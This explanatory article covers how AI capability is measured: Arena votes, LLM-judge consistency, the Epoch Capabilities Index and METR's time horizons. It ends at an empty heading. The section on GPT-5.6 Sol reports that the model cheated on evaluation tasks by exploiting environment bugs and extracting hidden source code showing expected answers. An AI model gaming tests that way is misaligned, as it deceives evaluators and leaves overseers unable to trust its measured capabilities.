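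Close scores at the top also make the order fragile. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing two carefully chosen votes out of 57,477 changed which model ranked first. With the second-placed model excluded from the data, it took 38 votes. This sensitivity would exist even if the models had a perfect order.

### How often preferences go round in a circle

Some leaderboards replace human voters with a language model. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such a judge is consistent. For each instruction, the judge compared three models' answers in pairs, and the researchers counted how often its preferences formed a circle or otherwise contradicted each other. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results, because judges often favour an answer for its position.

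With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the preferences were non-transitive on 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, with the highest rate when all three models were similar in quality. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23%. A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would be non-transitive 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible outcomes are non-transitive. GPT-3.5-Turbo was not much more consistent than chance, and the order of the two answers affected its judgments on over 96% of instructions.

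The contradictions mostly disappeared when the researchers averaged over instructions. Among 20 models, they found no case in which A beat B overall, B beat C and C beat A. The win rates still broke the product rule. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so GPT-4-Turbo should have done the same, but it won 72%. Small deviations matter when a leaderboard compares every model with one fixed opponent. When the researchers ranked the models against each of the 20 in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same place throughout. A tournament in which every model meets every other avoids having to choose that opponent.

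Human votes also depart from the product rule. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) analysed 15,001 Arena votes on 74 pairs among 32 models. The cyclic part of the results was larger than sampling noise would explain (p = 0.008), so no single score per model could fit the votes. As the example of A, B and C showed, this can happen even if the models have a clear order.

Xing attributes this to voters' limited attention. They may split evenly between two answers because the answers are equally good, or because one contains a serious error that few people notice. Bradley-Terry scores treat both cases as a small difference in quality. If some differences are easier to notice than others, the scores can put models in the wrong order even when the better answer wins every pairwise majority, much as in Bertrand's three-player game.

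Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, had far more data, about 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, and looked at closely related models. Llama 3 70B beat its smaller sibling Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, although their results against other models implied 60.3%. To measure this, the researchers multiplied the difference between two models' scores by a factor that depends on how closely the models are related:

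log-odds(i beats j) = kᵢⱼ(sᵢ − sⱼ).

Compared with unrelated models, k was 1.37 for versions of one model, 1.26 for different sizes in one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. A factor of 1.37 turns a predicted 70% into 76%. The factors for a smaller set of votes from 2025 were also above 1 but less precise.

Bakshi and colleagues point out that this seems to conflict with Xing's explanation. If differences between similar answers are hard to notice, votes between related models should be closer to even, but they are more lopsided. Bakshi and colleagues suggest that near-copies share most of their qualities, so voters compare them on the few details that differ. Limited attention could still matter in other comparisons.

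Multiplying a score difference by a positive number can't change which model is the favourite, so a single number can still rank the models even when it gets the odds between related models wrong. The corrected scores left the leaderboard order almost unchanged. Statistical models that allow for cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, did almost no better on new votes. On this evidence, intransitivity is a smaller problem for the overall Arena ranking than for the odds implied by the scores.

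### Whose preferences the number averages

An overall ranking can still be a poor guide for particular groups of users. Suppose three equally large groups of voters compare three models. The first group ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Every voter is consistent, but A beats B two to one, B beats C two to one and C beats A two to one, so all three models get equal ratings. Combining benchmarks can create the same kind of cycle.

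*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) looked for such differences by ranking 52 models separately for each language family, using about 89,000 Arena comparisons in 116 languages. The top five models in the overall ranking moved by 5 to 14 places on average, and Grok-4 came last for Afro-Asiatic languages. Some of this movement is probably noise, because the analysis accepted groups with as few as 50 votes, fewer than the number of models.

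They also report that about 72% of decisive votes cancel out, each matched by an opposite vote on the same two models. This is weaker evidence of conflicting groups than it sounds, because the same figure would arise if every voter had a 64% chance of preferring the better model. Of every 100 votes, 36 would then go to the other model and cancel 36 of the remaining 64, for a total of 72. Their comparison of languages is more informative because it at least tests whether the disagreement follows a pattern.

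*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) suggests that people broadly agree on general quality, such as truthfulness, but that their preferences about style can form cycles. Its preference model, designed for training language models, represents the two separately.

### Controlling for length and style

Longer and more neatly formatted answers tend to win votes, so some leaderboards try to remove this advantage. Arena's style control adds the differences in length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry equation. In simplified form,

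log-odds(i beats j) = sᵢ − sⱼ + β × (difference in style).

The score s then estimates how often a model would win if both answers had the same length and format.

Xu and colleagues applied a similar correction for length to their tournament of 20 models, and the model yi-large-preview fell from first place to fourth. The rank correlation between their ranking and Arena's rose from 85.4% to 96.4%, a much larger gain than they got from replacing the fixed opponent with a tournament. However, they used Arena's style-controlled ranking, which had already removed much of the effect of length, so the better agreement doesn't show that the corrected ranking is closer to what users want.

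Correcting for answer length changes what the rating measures. If voters choose longer answers because they look more thorough, the correction brings the rating closer to the quality of the content. If the extra length contains explanations that users need, the correction stops the rating from counting part of that quality. The votes alone can't distinguish these cases because they don't record why someone chose an answer.

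## The Epoch Capabilities Index: one number from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks into one scale, which covers models released since 2023. Each benchmark works only over a limited range, because weak models all score close to zero on a hard one and strong models all score close to 100% on an easy one. Models also improve so quickly that a benchmark may stop separating the best of them within months. To compare models that have never taken the same benchmark, Epoch AI uses mathematics similar to that of game ratings, which can compare two players who have never met if a chain of opponents links them.

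The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). The researchers work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind funded the study.

### A benchmark in place of an opponent

The method gives each model one number, its capability C. It gives each benchmark two numbers, a difficulty D and a discrimination α, which measures how sharply scores rise with capability near that difficulty. Then

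expected score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. The link function σ is the S-shaped curve assumed to turn the gap between capability and difficulty into a score. Elo ratings use the same curve. Psychologists call statistical models of this kind item response theory and use them to compare students who sat different exams.

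To get from a score to a gap, one runs the equation backwards:

C − D = ln(score / (1 − score)) / α.

Suppose a benchmark has a discrimination of 1, and two models score 88% and 27% on it. Since ln(0.88/0.12) is about 2, the first model is two units above the benchmark's difficulty. Since ln(0.27/0.73) is about −1, the second is one unit below it, so the models are about three units apart. With a discrimination of 1.5, the same scores would put them only two units apart, because scores would change faster with capability.

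Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4 on the public scale.

| Model's capability | Expected score on WeirdML (discrimination 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (discrimination 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model has to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. A model with an ECI of 140 should score higher on WeirdML than on ARC-AGI, and the reverse should be true at 150, so which benchmark is harder depends on the model.

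The equation puts the models in a fixed order. Epoch AI allows only positive discriminations, so a model with a higher capability has a higher expected score on every benchmark. Allowing for chance, this is the condition for ranking systems by one number. The condition is an assumption of the index, and real scores can violate it.

### Connecting models through shared benchmarks

Suppose an easy and a hard benchmark both have a discrimination of 1, and three models have these scores:

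| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 27% | no score |
| Middle | 88% | 27% |
| New | no score | 88% |

The old and new models have no benchmark in common. But the middle model is three units above the old one on the easy benchmark, and the new model is three units above the middle one on the hard benchmark, so the new model is six units above the old one. The equation also predicts the scores missing from the table, about 99% for the new model on the easy benchmark and about 2% for the old model on the hard one.

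One shared model is enough here only because we assumed values for the discriminations. In practice we have to estimate them from the data, which requires at least two models tested on both benchmarks. If the two models look twice as far apart on one benchmark as on the other, the first benchmark has twice the discrimination of the second.

Ho and colleagues fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and discriminations at once, using 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This was about a fifth of the 6,802 scores in a full table. They minimized the squared errors plus a small penalty that discouraged extreme values.

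The fit treats each benchmark as one item, no matter how many questions it has. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions and answers would stay the same. Adding a second scissors player to rock-paper-scissors distorted the Elo ratings in much the same way.

### Two models as fixed points

Benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the expected scores, because each gap between capability and difficulty stays the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every discrimination doesn't change the expected scores either. The 2025 study therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its discrimination to 1. On that scale, OpenAI's GPT-5 has a capability of about 2.65.

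The public index uses two models instead, setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If these were the old and new models in the example, the six units between them would become 20 points, and the middle model would score 140. The scale's zero is arbitrary, so these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The anchors fix the scale as melting ice and steam do for Celsius, but they are less independent of the other measurements. Epoch AI estimates the anchors' capabilities together with those of every other model, whereas the melting point of ice doesn't depend on what else a laboratory measures. If new scores made GPT-5 look further ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet than before, GPT-5 would stay at 150 and the scores of the models that aren't anchors would change. Because the anchors' scores are fixed, they have no margin of error, and every other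 model's margin describes its position relative to them.

Fixing two points on the scale leaves the spacing between them open. The link function determines that spacing, as the choice of mercury or alcohol does in a thermometer.

### The index in late 2026

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models. A June 2026 version of Epoch AI's *Overview* had 41. Epoch AI runs 13 of the 59 itself, takes scores for 32 from other organisations' leaderboards, and relies on developers' own reports for the other 14, most of which are older tests.

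Epoch AI adjusts the scores before fitting them. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guesses gets 25%, so Epoch AI rescales the scores so that 25% becomes zero and 70% becomes 60%. It also corrects for faulty questions. The first version of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, had errors in 43% of the problems in its first three tiers. The highest possible score was therefore 57%, and a score of 40% becomes about 70%.

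Epoch AI has also replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one, which starts from loose assumptions about the unknown numbers and uses the scores to narrow them down. This gives each AI model a range of plausible capabilities. Epoch AI publishes the average of that range and an interval that has a 90% probability of containing the model's capability if the fit's assumptions are right. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives better-justified margins of error as a reason for the change.

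Perfect scores are a problem for the new method. On the logistic curve, when the discrimination is 1, a score of 99% implies a capability 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, 99.9% implies 6.9 units, and 100% implies an infinite distance. Epoch AI treats any score above 99.9% as 99.9%. This cutoff is a convention, and Tim H (2026) argues in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice affects the results.

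Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first on the index with 166, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. In November, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a new record of 174, set by Claude Fable 5.2. Some of the eight-point gap between Astra and Fable 5.2 may come from changes in the index, because a model's value can shift when Epoch AI adds benchmarks and refits the data, even if the model has no new scores.

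### How well one number predicts scores

Ho and colleagues checked their equation by comparing its predicted scores with the actual ones. They measured the match with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. R² averaged 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. These figures mainly show how well one number per model summarises the data used to estimate it, because the paper doesn't present them as predictions of scores held back from the fit.

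A stricter check used METR's time horizon, which is roughly how long a skilled person takes on tasks that a model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models that had time horizons. The line predicted the horizons of the remaining models with an R² of 0.85. The 18 single benchmarks with enough data for the comparison usually did worse, with a median R² of 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but from only about ten models.

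This is good evidence that the index measures something beyond the quirks of its own benchmarks. The check would be hard to repeat with the current version because METR's time horizon is now one of the 59 benchmarks, so the index would partly be compared with itself.

The prediction errors follow a pattern on some benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which includes images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on programming and Google DeepMind more on images. The pattern fits the "Claudiness" that Burnham found in much the same data.

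The equation cannot represent such strengths and weaknesses. Ho and colleagues assume that one number captures capability, though they write that this "is of course not the case." They made the assumption to see whether the simplest version of the method would give useful results, and they suggest versions with several dimensions as future work.

A high value also doesn't show whether a model is good enough for a particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest values on the index, but neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

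### How the curve sets the distances

Even if the equation predicted every score perfectly, the distances between models would depend on the choice of curve. Lewis (2026) therefore argues in *General capability* that the index is not a true interval scale. He accepts that a model with a higher value is probably more capable, but he does not accept that anyone has measured how much more capable it is.

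If three models score 27%, 50% and 88% on one benchmark, the logistic curve makes the gap in estimated capability between the second and third twice as large as the gap between the first and second. Statisticians also use a lopsided curve, the complementary log-log, which approaches 100% quickly and 0% slowly. With that curve, the second gap is about 1.4 times as large as the first. With its mirror image, which approaches 100% slowly and 0% quickly, it is about 2.7 times as large. All three curves rank the models in the same order.

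Lewis argues that other curves can fit benchmark data as well as the index's curve, so the scores can't show which one is right. A badly chosen curve could still fit visibly worse than a good one, since many models take several benchmarks. He also objects that the equation requires every benchmark's curve to have the same shape, which may only be shifted or stretched. On every benchmark, whether it tests programming or vision, a rise from 22% to 37% must then represent about as much capability as a rise from 88% to 94%.

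Without that requirement, the scale gives only an order, because one can stretch any part of it and redraw each benchmark's curve to fit the same scores. Mokken scaling, a method from psychology, doesn't need the requirement and ranks people without measuring the distances between them.

Lewis doesn't think the choice of curve distorts the overall picture much. Models' index values correlate with their ranks at about 0.97, so a chart of progress looks similar if it plots ranks instead of values. But this correlation is weak evidence either way, because numbers from a normal distribution correlate with their own ranks at √(3/π), or about 0.98, whatever they measure. It shows that the index values have no strange gaps or outliers, but not that equal steps on the index are equal amounts of capability.

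Ranks would be a bad measure of progress because they depend on how often companies release models. A company that reaches a much better model in a single release adds one place to the top of the ranking, but it would add a hundred places if it reached the same model through a hundred small upgrades.

Game ratings avoid part of this problem because equal rating differences multiply the odds of winning by the same factor. On the index, the same increase has different effects on different benchmarks because they differ in discrimination. A ten-point increase multiplies the odds (the expected score divided by the expected shortfall from 100%) by about 2.2 on WeirdML and by about 8 on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI could make the effect the same on every benchmark by including only benchmarks with equal discrimination. Lewis points out that this would give an interval scale of success at benchmark questions,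 but that success need not rise in proportion to the ability the questions are meant to test.

### Benchmarks designed around current models

Claims about the speed of progress depend on the distances between scores, because they compare how far the best models moved in different periods. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier of capability rose by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.689 a year afterwards. The ratio of 1.95 is just below the factor of two that they had set as their threshold for an acceleration. In simulated histories with no acceleration, their procedure falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

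Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a clear acceleration in several measures around the time the first reasoning models came out in 2024. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to check than those in programming and mathematics.

Lewis offers another explanation. Benchmark designers want to distinguish the best current models from each other and from the next ones, so they choose tasks on which those models differ. From 2024, many new benchmarks tested mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. Adding these benchmarks shifts what the index measures as general capability towards those strengths. Newer models' scores would then rise faster than before, even if progress in other areas had continued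 at the same rate.

In Lewis's analysis, benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have on average about 1.5 times the discrimination of earlier ones. Without the penalty on extreme values, which pulls the discriminations closer together, they have about twice as much. The higher a benchmark's discrimination, the less capability a given rise in scores represents. With the penalty, going from 27% to 88% on a newer benchmark therefore counts for about two-thirds as much as the same rise on an older one, compared with about half as much without the penalty. The penalty thus makes gains on newer benchmarks look about a third larger, relative to gains on older ones.

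Higher discrimination does not prove that the acceleration is an artefact, because better-made tests would also have it, and Lewis calls his evidence "far from conclusive." One of the measures that Epoch AI examined, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. His explanation predicts this, since WeirdML is a single benchmark with low discrimination, but a speed-up limited to certain kinds of task would also explain it. He suspects that the measures that did accelerate share a distortion, because they also rely on newer and more discriminating tests for the strongest models. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence of a real acceleration than it seems.

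Schools have a similar problem when they combine tests for different ages into one scale of progress. According to Lewis, some methods make older children's progress appear to speed up and others make it appear to slow down, with little evidence to show which is right. School test designers have much better data than the index does. A question bank may contain hundreds of items, each tried on thousands of people. When Lewis wrote, the index covered about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and most models had scores on only a minority of the benchmarks.

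### The case for a linear scale

Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It regards the absolute values as meaningless and warns that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the index. When the index launched, for example, a five-point rise corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. But Epoch AI does treat a change in the slope of the trend as a sign that progress has sped up or slowed down.

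The best evidence for this view is that the index has simple relationships with quantities that were not used to fit it. The 2025 study fitted its equation without release dates or information about computing power. Even so, capabilities rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithms of both training computation and the time horizon. A badly distorted scale would be unlikely to produce both straight lines. Temperature gained credibility in a similar way, when measurements with gas thermometers followed simple laws.

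The law for computation is still rough. Ho and colleagues estimated it separately for three families of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each. Their slopes imply that ten times as much computation adds about 0.41 units in the first LLaMA family, 0.46 in LLaMA 2 and 0.28 in LLaMA 3.1. These figures would match if an equal step on the index always took an equal multiple of computation. They may differ because Meta changed its training methods between families, but four models per family are too few to tell.

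A straight-line trend also can't show which of two related quantities is the true measure of capability. In Ho and colleagues' formula, the time horizon is an exponential function of their capability score. Someone could publish that exponential as the index instead. It would rank the models the same way and predict every benchmark score equally well, but steady progress on the old scale would become exponential growth on the new one.

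The distances still carry some information. In the example of three models with scores of 27%, 50% and 88%, the second step was larger than the first on all three curves, and only the ratio changed. A claim that one large gap is wider than another may therefore hold on any reasonable curve, while a claim that it is exactly twice as wide depends on the logistic curve. The ranking is most reliable for models that are far apart, because a different mix of benchmarks could easily reverse the order of two models that are close together. In the 2025 study, the top ten models were within about 0.2 units of each other, which is less than half a year of progress at the average rate of 0.55 units a year.

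### Models with equal scores

Two models with the same general value can have different expected scores on the same benchmark, although the equation implies that their expected scores should be equal. Epoch AI's indices for particular fields show these differences. They use the same scale as the general index, so a model with 160 for mathematics does as well on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect from a model with a general value of 160. A model with 170 for mathematics and 160 for software could have about the same general value as one with 165 for both.

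Lee's analysis describes a similar real case. GPT-6 Astra scored two points higher than Claude Fable 5.1 on the general index and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167. Someone choosing a model to write programs would have had a reason to prefer Fable 5.1, despite its lower general score. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its field.

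The index can't be used to determine which systems count as the same either, because Epoch AI has to decide that before calculating it. Epoch AI treats results as belonging to one model if they share a name and a release date. If that model has several scores on a benchmark, for instance from different amounts of thinking effort, Epoch AI keeps the highest. Versions of GPT-4o released on different days count as different models, even if their index values were equal.

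## METR's time horizon: capability measured in minutes

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, measures capability in human working time, which is meaningful on its own, unlike a point on the Epoch index. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how many minutes or hours the task takes a skilled human. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), where it estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

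The horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, though people often mistake it for the time a model can work on its own. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

### Timing people and fitting a curve

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to complete tasks as quickly as they can. A program usually checks the result. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from only the successful attempts. If three people succeed in 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the task counts as 60 minutes long, whereas the ordinary average would be 70.

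The current set has 228 tasks, typically with about four human attempts at each, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis by two statisticians at UC Berkeley. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate.

METR then runs the model about six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results:

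ln(p / (1 − p)) = β(log₂ h − log₂ t).

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how much success falls each time the length doubles. With a horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.6, a model should complete 65% of one-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. The equation closely resembles Epoch AI's, with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty, but Epoch AI infers difficulty from the models' scores, while METR measures it by timing people.

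How long a task takes people accounts for only part of how hard it is for a model. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest. Another model with the same horizon could succeed at a different third, so the horizon doesn't identify a model.

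### What a unit with a true zero adds

METR's horizon is on a ratio scale of task length, unlike the Epoch index, because time has a true zero. The measure also has a reference point outside AI, since anyone with the tasks could time people again without running a model. METR fits a separate curve for each model, so a new release doesn't change the horizons of older ones.

The horizon still depends on the choice of tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The estimates changed somewhat, though most stayed within the old margins of error.

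The horizon also depends on who does the timed work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. METR thinks its times are probably too long, because contractors lack the background knowledge of someone who does the job every day. On tasks from METR's own code, its staff were about ten times as fast as contractors. If every task time were ten times too long, the correct horizons would be a tenth as long, but the order of the models and the ratios between their horizons would stay the same. The ranking could change only if contractors are slower relative to experts on some kinds of task than on others.

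### Two systems that change places

Suppose system A has a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.6, and system B has a horizon of 90 minutes and a slope of 1.2.

| Task length | Success of A | Success of B |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% | 96% |
| 1 hour | 65% | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 38% |
| 8 hours | 23% | 5% |

A ranks first by the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the odds of success are 4 to 1. We find it by halving the 50% horizon ln(4)/β times, which is 2.3 times for A and 1.2 times for B. The 80% horizon is about 24 minutes for A and about 40 minutes for B, so B ranks first by that measure.

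The curves cross at 67.5 minutes, where both systems succeed 62% of the time, so neither is better at every task length. B suits someone who needs short jobs done reliably, and A someone who will accept several failures to get one success on a long job. The curves can cross because METR's equation has a separate slope for each model, whereas Epoch AI's has one for each benchmark.

Fitting a separate slope for each model can lower a model's horizon when its results improve. If we changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes and fitted the curve again, its 50% horizon would fall by about 25%. The extra successes make the curve steeper, and the steeper curve reaches 50% at a shorter task length.

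Real models may not cross in this way. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) raises the possibility that a model's risk of failure is constant for each minute a task would take a human. Its success rate would then halve each time the task grew by the length of the model's 50% horizon. The 80% horizon would be about 32% of the 50% horizon for every model, so models would rank in the same order at any success rate.

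Nguyen and Fithian tested another restriction, a logistic curve with the same slope for all 26 models in their data. On tasks held back from the fit, the shared slope beat METR's separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy. Curves with the same slope never cross, so this is evidence that many apparent crossings are noise. The true slopes may still differ, since a shared slope could predict better just because there is too little data to estimate 26 slopes well.

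### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended mainly on how METR scored cheating. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its usual harness, the software that manages a model's tools and attempts during a test.

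| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR estimates a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model. If cheating counts as failure, Sol is about level with Opus 4.6 and below Mythos Preview, and Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* ranks it the same way. If METR discards the attempts in which Sol cheated, Sol is well above Opus 4.6. It also passes 16 hours, but it may not be ahead of Mythos Preview, because 16 hours is only a lower bound for that model. If cheating counts as success, Sol appears to be far ahead of both.

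The last two comparisons are unfair to the Claude models because they change the scoring rule only for Sol. METR normally counts cheating as failure, so a fair comparison would rescore all three models.

None of the rules is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its capability. Counting it as a success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Discarding it, which seems neutral, left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The upper end of the resulting interval was 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

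METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it believes Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models on software and research tasks. It also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

The comparison with Opus 4.6 would be uncertain even if no model cheated. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set and failed too few to show where its ability ends. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

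METR has since turned to other tasks. Its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026) used five, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and a set of conceptual arguments to assess. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newest results, published in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A longer time horizon on tasks that a program can check is therefore weak evidence of better judgment.

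### Other kinds of work

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the method to fields such as self-driving and computer use, where the data are less detailed. METR found similar exponential trends but different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. For a model with a two-hour horizon in software, a horizon three orders of magnitude shorter would be about seven seconds. A claim that a model has a two-hour horizon is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of work.

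Minutes may be the wrong unit in some fields. Nguyen and Fithian note that when METR looked at questions about videos, human time was only weakly related to the models' success. This may be because a long video takes a long time to watch even if the question is easy. When human time hardly affects success, the fitted curve is almost flat, so a small change in the results can greatly shift the point where it crosses 50%.

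Even within AI research, success can depend heavily on the kind of task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success varied more between types of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. Some of this difference could come from length, since some types of task may take longer than others.

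If we apply METR's equation to OpenAI's figures, placing the two groups of tasks at the middle of their ranges on a doubling scale (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours), the 50% horizon is about 2.2 hours, far below METR's figures for the best models of early 2026. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. The data support a shorter horizon on real work, which is messier and harder to check. They are less reliable as a measure of the trend, because researchers may give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

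### Whether minutes are units of capability

Even a perfect measurement of task length might not measure capability in equal steps. Human completion time may itself grow exponentially with difficulty. Suppose the time a person needs, in minutes, is

time = 2^(difficulty − skill).

Someone with a skill of 5 then needs 64 minutes for a task of difficulty 11, 128 minutes for difficulty 12 and 256 minutes for difficulty 13. If each new model can handle tasks one step harder than the last, the horizon doubles with each model while capability rises by a constant amount. The exponential growth on METR's chart would then come from how people's working time increases with difficulty, and progress in AI could be steady.

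Psychologists' findings on completion times fit this picture fairly well. The times tend to be symmetric around their median on a logarithmic scale, and a more able person tends to take a constant fraction of a less able person's time. But these findings can't settle the matter, because nobody has an independent measure of difficulty in equal steps. The formula fits partly because we can define difficulty as the logarithm of the time.

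Treating minutes as equal units of capability also leads to the strange conclusion that one upgrade, from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, added more capability than all earlier progress in AI combined. METR's horizon rose from 293 minutes to 719, an increase of 426. On a logarithmic scale, that upgrade is 1.3 doublings, compared with 9.2 doublings from GPT-3.5 to Opus 4.5, since GPT-3.5 had a horizon of about 30 seconds.

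The example relies on an uncertain estimate. At the bottom of its interval, Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 5 hours, barely above Opus 4.5's, and the 80% horizon rose by only about 40% between the two models. But the problem doesn't depend on Opus 4.6. Whenever a quantity more than doubles, the increase is larger than its entire previous value, and METR's horizon has doubled many times.

This consequence could be acceptable. Employers pay for work by the hour, so a model that can do tasks twice as long might be worth about twice as much. Our intuitions about ability may also compress large differences, as our hearing does with loudness. These are reasonable arguments for using minutes as a rough measure of economic value, but weaker ones for using them as a measure of capability, because a model that completes half of all eight-hour test tasks can't necessarily do a day's work in a real job.

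Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line in METR's equation with a flexible curve relating human time to a task's difficulty for AI. They inferred difficulty from the models' successes and failures. It rose roughly in step with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. These differences in difficulty still depend on the logistic link function, as in the Epoch index.

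The flat stretch changes some models' horizons considerably, but it does not change the ranking if all models share a slope, because a task that is harder for one model is then harder for every model. Nguyen and Fithian also rescaled their capability estimates to match METR's chart. The rescaled values were almost identical to the horizons from the straight-line method, and closer to those horizons than their improved estimates in minutes were. METR's logarithmic chart may therefore show the models' relative capability more accurately than it shows their horizons in minutes. METR's human times extend only to about 30 hours, and the relationship between time and difficulty could flatten or steepen again beyond that.

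## GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3: one model with two scores

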